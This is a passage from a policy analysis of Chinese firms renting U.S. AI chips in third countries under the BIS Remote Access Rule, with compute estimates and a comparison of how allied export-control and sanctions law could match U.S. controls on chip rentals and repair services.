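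A much larger ByteDance project in Malaysia is less certain. w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that ByteDance was working with the cloud company Aolani to install the chips. Aolani's spokesperson said only that it was operating hardware worth about $100 million. At the project's price per chip, that would buy about 1,400 B200s, or 4% of the plan. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* reports that Nvidia had no objection to the deal, so there is little doubt about the deal itself, but the number of chips Aolani has since installed is unknown.

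Tencent, another Chinese technology company, made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider in December 2025 for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the think tank Carnegie Endowment (2026). Carnegie also counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that have sought restricted U.S. technology through cloud services in third countries, though some may not have obtained it. Press reports in November 2025 described about 2,300 chips in Indonesia from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, for the Shanghai company INF Tech. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* treats that chip count as confirmed.

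The table compares these cases with the Remote Access Rule's threshold of 12 million TPP, counting each chip at the B200's 36,000 TPP.

| Renter | Location and provider | Chips | Multiple of the threshold | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Norway, Nscale | More than 2,000 | 6 | Company filing |
| ByteDance | Malaysia, Aolani | 36,000 planned | 108 | Unnamed sources for the number; Nvidia for the deal |
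| Tencent | Japan | 15,000 | 45 | Carnegie Endowment |
| INF Tech | Indonesia | About 2,300 | 7 | Press reports; ChinaTalk |

The allegations against Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, go beyond renting. Alice Huang founded it in 2023. Nvidia approved it within four days, and it became the chipmaker's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Báo Mới's *Gần 12 tỷ USD đơn hàng chip Nvidia*, a Vietnamese account of a Wall Street Journal investigation, links it to Nvidia orders worth nearly $12 billion. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) reports that it is suspected of possible export-control violations.

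Bloomberg also reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Huang. That would be a case of exporting chips to China rather than renting them abroad, and if nobody had a licence to send them, the export broke rules that long predate the new one. These remain allegations, and they are better evidence of how well suppliers check cloud companies than of how much computing power China rents.

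### How much Chinese companies rent

Researchers measure computing power in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100. ChinaTalk's median estimate is that Chinese companies can use about 1.03 million H100-equivalents abroad, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million.

To get this figure, the author gave each known or suspected project a range of plausible sizes. The biggest uncertainty was a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that ByteDance uses with the U.S. cloud company Oracle. He added ranges for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, based on tender documents and other reports, and a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly picked a random value from each range and combined them. The author, who calls this part of his work "the mother of all uncertainties", partly guessed the ranges, so the true number could lie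 outside the spread of results.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) takes a simpler approach and estimates a lower and an upper limit. The lower limit, 670,000 H100-equivalents, is the sum of rentals that journalists and companies have reported. The upper limit starts from the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 and subtracts sales to China, sales to companies that do not offer cloud services, and chips reserved for leading U.S. developers. That leaves about 9 million for rent. Chinese companies would use that much only if they rented everything available, which they plainly do not. King thinks the real number is close to the lower limit if the reports are accurate.

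The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated about 1 million for 2026 and expects 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews.

These estimates of rented power are fairly close, but they are less independent than they look, since they probably rely on many of the same press reports. They differ much more over what China has at home:

| Estimate | Rented abroad | Held in China | Rented share of the total |
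|---|---|---|---|
| King, lower limit | 0.67 million | About 1.1 million | 38% |
| ChinaTalk, median | 1.03 million | About 1.8 million | 36% |
| Institute for Progress, 2026 | 1 million | About 3.6 million | 22% |

King's domestic figure is implied by *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which calculates that 670,000 rented H100-equivalents would raise China's total by about 60%. ChinaTalk's figure is the sum of 460,000 bought lawfully, 452,000 smuggled and 904,000 made in China. Part of the gap is due to timing, because ChinaTalk's data for some Chinese chipmakers stop in mid-2025. Press accounts of the Institute for Progress study also differ slightly on the rented share. The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom* gives 23% in 2026, and iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para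 obter chips* (2026) gives 24%.

Ending every rental would cut Chinese companies' computing power by about a fifth if the Institute for Progress is right, and by more than a third on the other two estimates. A second ChinaTalk article checked the total by estimating how much computing power Chinese companies need to train and run their models. It also arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but its author concedes that his method involved more guessing, and the check does not show where the chips are.

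Rentals probably give China at least as much computing power as smuggling does. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s were smuggled through 2025, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Distance is a weak reason to doubt that Chinese companies can use rented chips abroad for large training runs. ChinaTalk raises this doubt because signals take time to travel between China and a distant data centre. But during training, the chips exchange data with one another inside the data centre, and the developer needs the long-distance link mainly to send data and collect the finished model. One reader of the article suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle. Neither obstacle has stopped the largest companies. TechSpot, citing Financial Times interviews with people with direct knowledge, reports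 that Alibaba and ByteDance train their latest language models in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia.

### Is the threshold low enough?

BIS says the rule targets computing power "that can be used for training or running of advanced SI models". The threshold, 758 H100s, is tiny by the standards of the leading developers. If each chip delivers 40% of its peak speed, 758 H100s perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. The abandoned control on model weights started at 10²⁶ operations, which would take a tenant with 758 H100s more than ten years. Performing that many in 90 days would take about 32,500 H100s.

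Older models took much less computing power to train. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with about the same calculating speed, so 758 H100s could do the work in about five months. A tenant below the threshold could train a model that would have been impressive two years ago, or adapt a newer one, but could not keep up with the leading developers.

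Running a model takes fewer chips than training one. V3 has 671 billion weights, which need about 671 gigabytes of memory at one byte each, slightly more than an eight-chip H100 server has. At two servers per copy, the threshold allows 47 copies. That could support a substantial business service, though probably not a chatbot with tens of millions of daily users.

Every rental in the first table is thus at least six times the threshold. Rentals below the threshold could not easily replace them. To replace a million H100-equivalents, Chinese companies would need more than 1,300 separate rentals at unconnected data centres, and they could not combine these for one large training run.

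The low threshold counts only the computing power that Chinese companies can use, so a data centre with 50,000 chips and no Chinese customers stays below it. Garcia Herrero (2026) writes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that the threshold covers almost any AI data centre, which is true of sites with a large Chinese tenant but not of AI data centres in general.

The exemption for commercial recommender systems may weaken the rule more than the threshold does. ByteDance's main business is recommending videos, so it could claim the exemption for some of its rented chips, and an outsider would find it hard to check whether those chips also train a language model.

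### What a data centre can know about its tenant

Finding the owner of a large tenant is usually possible. Nscale earned most of its revenue from Spring, and a journalist needed only a filing to connect Spring to ByteDance. A provider contracted to supply thousands of chips can ask for the same information before service starts.

The difficulty grows when the Chinese user goes through a reseller or an AI company, because the data-centre operator has to rely on its customer to identify that user. According to iG, the Institute for Progress found that cloud providers and data-centre developers rarely disclose who their customers are or how much computing power each one uses, and that Chinese companies disclose very little. ChinaTalk asked the four major U.S. cloud companies what share of their computing power serves Chinese firms, and none would say.

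Many data-centre operators also know little about the machines they house. Only 16% of data centres in Southeast Asia are self-built, according to a study by the investment firm Natixis reported in The Business Times. In the rest, businesses put their own servers in a building that somebody else owns. The landlord sees how much electricity a tenant uses but may never learn who logs in. The server owner is much better placed to answer BIS's questions, but it may have no staff at the site.

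Even a provider that owns the servers can see only part of what they do. It knows how many chips a customer uses, for how long and with how much network traffic. It can often use these records to tell whether a customer is training a large model or running a chatbot, but not what the model is for. Training keeps thousands of connected chips busy for weeks, while demand for a chatbot rises and falls with the time of day. If the provider also supplies the training software, it can see more, because its own system manages the job.

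According to IAPS, the Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act covers only companies that rent out basic computing infrastructure and would leave out managed platforms, where a customer can train the same model. Managed platform providers are best able to recognise a training run, and IAPS recommends adding them to the bill.

Providers also have little financial reason to look closely at their customers. Natixis cites a calculation that a group of B200s bought mostly with debt must be rented out about 80% of the time to cover its monthly costs, so losing one Chinese tenant could push the provider into loss. Chip suppliers have a similar conflict of interest. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that its operations, finance and compliance teams evaluate and clear every cloud partner before it receives products. Megaspeed was approved within four days of its creation, when it was too new to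 have a record of customers to examine, though this does not prove that Nvidia skipped a step.

Some operators will have to collect this information from scratch. As recently as 31 May, BIS (2026) told bona fide data-centre operators that they did not have to stop existing activities that otherwise complied with the EAR. Operators who took that as permission to carry on had no obvious need to trace their customers' parent companies. They now have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

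### Inspectors and host governments

BIS cannot solve this problem with inspections. In 2023 CNAS researchers counted a single BIS export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia, though BIS may have added posts since. iG puts the number of data centres in Malaysia alone at 125, so visiting each one once a year would take more than two inspections a week. Even then, an inspector could count the chips but not see who uses them over the network.

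The rule deals with this by requiring sellers and data centres to collect the evidence, and by using each new chip order as a chance to check it. BIS would then have to examine records mainly when a licence application or a tip gives it a reason. But Bureaucracy Times points out that the rule does not publish the evidence of diversion for each of the five added countries, so outsiders have no baseline for measuring progress. Regular figures on licence applications, refusals and penalties would help.

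Host governments are better placed to inspect. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA. A regulator could use these figures to find imported chips that draw no power, a sign that someone has moved them. Since July 2025 Malaysia has also required a permit to export or re-ship U.S. AI chips. In February 2025 Singapore's prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging they had misled suppliers about who would receive servers.

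These measures govern where the chips go. None of them requires a data centre in Johor to report that its tenant is Chinese, and requiring it would hurt Malaysia economically. Natixis estimates that Chinese companies own or rent more than 45% of data-centre capacity in Malaysia and Thailand, against about 15% in Singapore. Even investors know little about who uses these buildings, so the estimate for the four Southeast Asian countries on BIS's list together ranges from 32% to 63%, depending on how many of the unknown tenants are Chinese.

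Outside the five countries, providers have no comparable duty under their own law. British, EU and Japanese export controls do not cover ordinary rentals, so neither Nscale nor Tencent's Japanese provider has to tell its own government about a Chinese tenant. Natixis says that deals in Japan are under review and that ByteDance's data centres in Finland may fall under the U.S. rule. If a provider ignored BIS, its own government would have no breach of domestic rules to investigate.

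Washington still has leverage over companies such as Nscale, which wants to list its shares in the United States and has contracts with Anthropic and Microsoft. Nscale would be reckless to risk the listing, those contracts and its supply of new chips for one tenant. A provider that sells mostly to Chinese customers and already has the chips it needs has much less to lose.

### Watching a renter and cutting one off

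Some people prefer rentals to chip sales because a government can monitor renters and end the service, but can't control a chip once it reaches China. This advantage depends on someone actually monitoring the renters. The Carnegie Endowment thinks Chinese companies most likely prefer data centres in third countries because Washington has more legal and practical power to collect intelligence inside the United States. Yet the new rule restricts only rentals abroad, which are harder to monitor.

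Washington was also late to gain the power to cut off renters. Carnegie reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new computing power for five to seven years. BIS had no licence requirement written for such contracts until November. Washington can now use the licence deadline to stop them.

However, a developer that has trained a model abroad can download it. Sending V3's weights over a one-gigabit connection would take about an hour and a half, and no government can recall them afterwards. Running the model at home is easier than training it there. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese companies lawfully bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which are slow at training but arguably better than the H100 at answering users' questions. A company can therefore rent chips for a few months to train a model, then run it for years on chips it owns.

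Ending a rental does more harm to a company that runs its models abroad than to one that only trains them there. If a Chinese app runs on rented chips in Malaysia, the service stops until the company finds other chips. If the company only trained its model there, ending the rental affects its next model. That still matters because AI models become outdated quickly. ServerNews reports that the Institute for Progress puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the American ones, so a model taken home today may be well behind within a year unless its developer can train a successor.

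Controlling access to a finished model differs from controlling rented chips. In 2026 the Commerce Secretary told Anthropic it needed a licence to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere in the world. Anthropic, which keeps the weights on servers it controls, shut off access. IAPS considers it unclear, however, whether BIS's powers cover customers who only send questions over the internet. A Chinese developer that trains its own model on rented chips holds the weights itself, so the data centre can withdraw only the chips.

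## Do allied governments lack the legal power or the will?

The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to match U.S. controls. A threat can change a minister's mind in that time, but it cannot give a government powers that only a parliament or the whole EU can grant. It therefore matters whether allies lack the legal power or the will to require licenses for repair work at advanced Chinese chip plants and for renting chips to Chinese companies.

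In a 2025 survey, CSIS found gaps in the allies' controls on end users, end uses and services, but concluded that allies have "most or all" of the legal powers they need. BIS has treated advanced chipmaking as related to weapons of mass destruction since October 2022, but EU governments do not, which CSIS calls "a political choice". CSIS cites the response to Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as a precedent, because allied officials told it they had used existing powers to impose restrictions they previously thought would need new laws.

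Russia is a good test of the claim because the allies clearly wanted to act.

### Service bans against Russia

The EU restricts trade with Russia mainly through a 2014 sanctions regulation, which it has expanded many times since the invasion. The regulation bans exports of many goods, including chipmaking equipment, and technical assistance related to them. Steptoe's *EU Council Adopts 19th Sanctions Package Against Russia*, a law firm's summary, describes exceptions that let national authorities permit trade in certain goods together with "related technical assistance". A Dutch engineer therefore may not repair a listed chipmaking machine in Russia without special permission, even if she brings no parts and teaches nobody, but she can do the same job at most advanced plants in China without a licence.

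The regulation also bans services that involve no goods. The EU added IT consultancy in October 2022 and some business and industrial-design software in December 2023. The 19th package of sanctions, which the European Commission's *EU adopts 19th package of sanctions against Russia* (2025) announced on 23 October 2025, went much further into computing. According to Crowell & Moring's *EU Adopts 19th Sanctions Package Against Russia* (2025), it restricted two kinds of service to the Russian government and Russian entities:

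- AI services, meaning access to models or to platforms for training, fine-tuning and running them;
- high-performance computing, including access to graphics processors, and quantum computing.

The law firm Ashurst gives 25 November 2025 as the start date and adds that EU persons now need prior authorisation to provide any service to the Russian government. Hughes Hubbard's *European Union Adopts 19th Sanctions Package Against Russia* notes that the EU imposed the same computing restrictions on Belarus.

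The EU restricted Russia's access to rented computing power a year before the U.S. Remote Access Rule took effect. The EU ban is broader in some ways, since it has no threshold like the 12 million TPP in the U.S. rule and expressly covers a customer who only sends questions to a model. But it applies to entities established in Russia, while coverage under the U.S. rule depends on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered, no matter where the company operates. If the EU copied its Russian ban for China, ByteDance could still try to rent chips through its Singapore subsidiary, and the EU would have to show that the service went indirectly to the parent in China.

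In April 2026 the EU's 20th package banned maintenance services for Russia's icebreakers and liquefied natural gas tankers, according to 1848's *EU adopts 20th package of sanctions against Russia*, a copy of the Commission's announcement. This is the closest parallel to a ban on servicing ASML's machines in China, because Russia already has the ships and needs help maintaining them. The Latvian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *On 23 April 2026, the European Union approved 20th package of sanctions* (2026) describes the icebreaker ban as applying to EU nationals, so an EU engineer could not avoid it by moving abroad, while the EU's dual-use rules on technical assistance do not cover EU nationals who live elsewhere.

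Other allies also restricted trade with Russia. Japan banned accounting and management consulting services to Russia in September 2022 under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, which also contains its export controls. The UK banned IT consultancy and design services that December. South Korea, which had stayed out of the 2014 sanctions, joined the international controls in March 2022, and Taiwan keeps a separate list of goods for Russia and Belarus.

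### Sanctions law and China

Sanctions are part of the EU's foreign policy, not its trade policy. They can target a country, list companies and ban any kind of service, none of which the Dual-Use Regulation allows for ordinary commercial work. German officials told CSIS that a restriction on a single country has to take the form of sanctions.

The EU has used this freedom against countries other than Russia. It has banned exports of selected machinery and telecommunications equipment to Kyrgyzstan to stop goods from reaching Russia through it, according to OSW's *20th sanctions package* (2026). It also keeps a list of companies under stricter export controls, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) calls the EU's "Entity List". The 19th package added 45 companies to it, 17 of them in China, Hong Kong, India and Thailand. In April 2026 the EU listed a Chinese state-owned entity under its Belarus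 sanctions for the first time, for helping to produce military goods, according to *Russian energy revenues, trade, crypto and military industries targeted*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

EU law lets governments restrict Chinese companies by name, but they have done so because of what those companies supplied to Russia and Belarus, not because the companies made advanced chips. The EU could probably list a Chinese chipmaker whose products it found in Russian weapons, but the legal reason would be the company's trade with Russia, and the company could ask to come off the list once that trade stopped.

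A ban aimed at China's chip industry itself would need the agreement of all 27 EU governments. Agreement was not easy even on sanctions against Russia. When the EU adopted its 20th sanctions package alongside a €90 billion loan for Ukraine, its foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, said it had "finally broken the deadlock", as quoted in EEAS's *Russia's war of aggression against Ukraine*.

Agreement on China would be harder because there has been no event comparable to Russia's invasion of a neighbour of the EU. The case against Chinese chip plants rests largely on how their products might help China's army. The costs would also fall unevenly. Most member states have no toolmaker like ASML, so a service ban would cost them little directly, but they could lose exports of cars, food or machinery if Beijing retaliated. China's ambassador in The Hague warned in 2022 that his country "won't just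 swallow this", CSIS reports.

The Russian example therefore supports part of the CSIS claim. Allied governments can ban repair work and rented computing power when they want to. But EU countries imposed those bans together under sanctions law, so the example does not show that the Netherlands could do the same alone under its export-control law.

### The 2023 understanding

The first allied controls on chipmaking tools resulted from U.S. persuasion. In late January 2023 the United States reached a deal with the Netherlands and Japan that some officials preferred to call an "understanding," according to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*. The three governments never published it, which CSIS attributes to fear of Chinese retaliation.

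Washington had imposed its own controls the previous October without waiting for its partners. According to CSIS, it did so because Chinese chipmakers were buying equipment as fast as they could and because the Biden administration wanted to show that it would not ask allies to bear costs it refused to bear itself. Acting first made the request easier for allies to accept. The current administration has approved H200 sales to China, so the Dutch government can argue that Washington is now asking allies to bear costs it won't bear itself.

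People with knowledge of the understanding confirmed to CSIS that the Netherlands and Japan would restrict advanced lithography machines and stop their companies from replacing the U.S. tools that China could no longer buy. CSIS speculated that the understanding might also cover consulting on such machines. Japan's controls took effect that July and the Dutch ones in September.

In February 2023 Kevin Wolf told the Senate that the deal had no controls on what Dutch or Japanese citizens did for advanced Chinese plants, nothing like the Entity List, and no specific controls on China's production of its own chipmaking equipment. The delay also helped Chinese buyers. Their imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan, according to a Financial Times analysis that the 2025 CSIS survey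 cites.

The Dutch choice of legal basis helps explain why services were missing. Before the controls appeared, the CSIS paper on the deal pointed to Article 4 of the Dual-Use Regulation, which lets a government require a licence for unlisted items that may be intended for use in connection with weapons of mass destruction. The Dutch cabinet could have used it without a vote in parliament or among EU governments. CSIS suggests that the US government stressed the link between chips and Chinese nuclear weapons partly to remind the Dutch government of this option.

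The Dutch government used Article 9 instead, which gives no power over labour such as repairs. Article 8, on technical assistance, has the same weapons condition as Article 4. If the government had found that lithography machines at particular Chinese plants might contribute to nuclear weapons, it could probably have required licences for repairing them as well as exporting them. But that would have meant treating some of ASML's largest customers as possible suppliers to a weapons programme, and ASML could have challenged the link from a machine to a chip, a supercomputer and finally a warhead. On a broad reading, the government had the power, but it had good reasons not to use it.

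A security argument had persuaded the Dutch before. In October 2020 their defence ministry concluded in an internal memo that continued exports of advanced chip technology would make it more likely that a NATO country would one day face advanced weapons. The memo also mentioned an "emphatic appeal" from Washington. Nobody has shown that persuasion, which led to controls on machines, can also lead to controls on engineers' work.

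### Exemptions in December 2024

The foreign direct product rule that BIS widened in December 2024 covers many foreign chipmaking tools bound for China. But BIS exempted tools shipped from 33 countries, unless the exporter belongs to a company from China or another arms-embargoed country. The 33 are Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, the UK, 23 other EU members, Australia, Canada, Iceland, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland. South Korea and Taiwan are not exempt.

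BIS explained that the exempted governments belong to the multilateral control regimes and "have the authority to control key SME [semiconductor manufacturing equipment] items of concern". It did not require them to have used that authority, so Greece and Portugal are exempt whether or not they have ever restricted a chipmaking tool. BIS thus agreed with CSIS that these allies have enough legal power over equipment.

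A country outside the list can earn the exemption for its China-bound tools by adopting "equivalent" controls. Under BIS's definition, the country must put the same item on its control list and review licences under the same policy. The Netherlands might not meet this standard if it had to, because it decides licences case by case, whereas BIS generally presumes denial for advanced Chinese-owned plants.

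The results are hard to interpret. Within seven weeks of the rule, the Netherlands and Japan announced that they would control more equipment, although they were already exempt. South Korea had the most to gain from matching, and in August 2024 it had given itself the power to go beyond the international lists. Yet it had not matched the rule when CSIS published its survey the following March. The Dutch and Japanese may have promised the new controls in return for the exemption, or four months may have been too short for Seoul. South Korean chipmakers also had more than $20 billion invested in plants in Dalian and Xi'an, and CSIS describes the government as wary of Chinese retaliation.

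The Netherlands took over licensing of two older ASML machines 11 months after Washington claimed control of them, which suggests that a threat can work. In Germany, a request was enough, although the government was reluctant when U.S. officials asked it in early 2024 to stop shipments of Zeiss optics to China. That July, it added wafer-inspection and etching equipment to its national control list, and officials told CSIS that they did so to align with the United States.

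None of these episodes showed whether allies would restrict services. The exemption applied only to goods, so an ally could keep it while its engineers continued to repair machines at advanced Chinese plants. No ally has yet had to choose between its service business in China and something it values more.

### Three causes of the gaps

The table sorts the main gaps by cause. Sanctions appear separately because governments can use them only for foreign policy or security reasons, and EU governments must do so jointly.

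| Cause | Missing control | Where |
|---|---|---|
| No power in export-control law | Licences for ordinary chip rentals | EU, Netherlands, Germany, UK, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan |
| No power in export-control law | A list of barred foreign companies | EU, Netherlands, Germany |
| No power in export-control law | Any licence for repair labour | Taiwan |
| Power limited to weapons or military uses | Licences for repair labour at advanced chip plants | EU, Netherlands, Germany, UK, Japan, South Korea |
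| Power limited to weapons or military uses | Licences for unlisted parts because a plant makes advanced chips | All of them |
| Power available but unused | Sanctions on services to Chinese chip plants | EU if all members agree; UK and Japan on their own |
| Power available but unused | Routine refusal of licences for listed parts going to advanced Chinese plants | Netherlands, Japan |
| Power available but unused | National controls on chipmaking tools beyond the international lists | South Korea, as of March 2025 |

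For parts, allied governments mostly lack the will to match U.S. controls. The Dutch and Japanese governments already license many of the important parts, and each could refuse more applications now. Labour is harder to classify because a government's power depends on how broadly it interprets "weapons of mass destruction". Rentals are the clearest case where governments lack the legal power.

### What it would take to match the U.S. rules

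To match the U.S.-person control, the EU could add the production of advanced chips to the uses that trigger Article 8. The European Commission would propose the change, and the European Parliament and a qualified majority of governments, not all of them, would have to approve it. But the last overhaul of the regulation took from 2016 to 2021, and lawmakers cut the Commission's draft considerably. An amendment could not realistically take effect within the MATCH Act's 150 days.

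National routes would be quicker:

- **Netherlands.** Parliament could add a licence requirement to the Strategic Services Act, though a company might argue that only the EU may regulate such services. While the government is fighting the U.S. bill, it is unlikely to propose this. It might do so later as part of a joint decision with Japan.
- **Germany.** The Foreign Trade and Payments Act lets the government restrict foreign trade to protect essential security interests. It could probably add a section on advanced chip plants to its existing rules on technical assistance without a new statute, subject to the same objection about EU powers. Berlin has little reason to go first, because the best-known service business is Dutch.
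- **United Kingdom.** Ministers could extend the control on technical assistance by order, much as they added China to the military end-use control in 2022. The cost would be small, since Britain has no toolmaker comparable to ASML, but so would the effect on China.
- **Japan.** The bans on services to Russia suggest that the government could license repair work under its existing act if it joined an international effort. Doing so against China without partners would be much harder to justify. Tokyo Electron's dependence on Chinese sales makes a Japanese initiative improbable, though not a joint one.
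- **South Korea.** The legislature would have to extend the Foreign Trade Act's service controls beyond weapons of mass destruction. This looks unlikely while Samsung and SK Hynix run large plants in China that depend on Beijing's goodwill.
- **Taiwan.** It would need an entirely new control on services. It may be the most willing, because it already restricts chipmaking equipment for China specifically and reviews some engineers' travel there.

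A licence requirement also needs officials to apply it, and CSIS treats administrative capacity as a condition separate from legal power and will. The United States gave BIS $222.4 million in fiscal year 2024, almost twice what Germany planned to spend on its licensing office in 2025. Because ASML and Tokyo Electron keep engineers at Chinese plants full time, an ally would probably have to license whole service contracts instead of single visits.

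Matching the Remote Access Rule would be harder. The EU could adapt the wording of its Russian ban, but all 27 governments would again have to agree, and it would have to add a threshold and exemptions if it wanted to spare small customers as BIS does. A separate regulation on renting computing power could avoid the veto but would take years. Britain and Japan could use their sanctions powers, while South Korea and Taiwan would probably need new laws.

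Allied governments have little incentive to do any of this soon. The U.S. rule already covers the advanced chips in their data centres, so they would damage relations with Beijing by adopting a control that Washington largely enforces without them. They would have more reason to act if local providers began to ignore BIS, or if Chinese tenants moved to data centres filled with chips that U.S. law does not cover.
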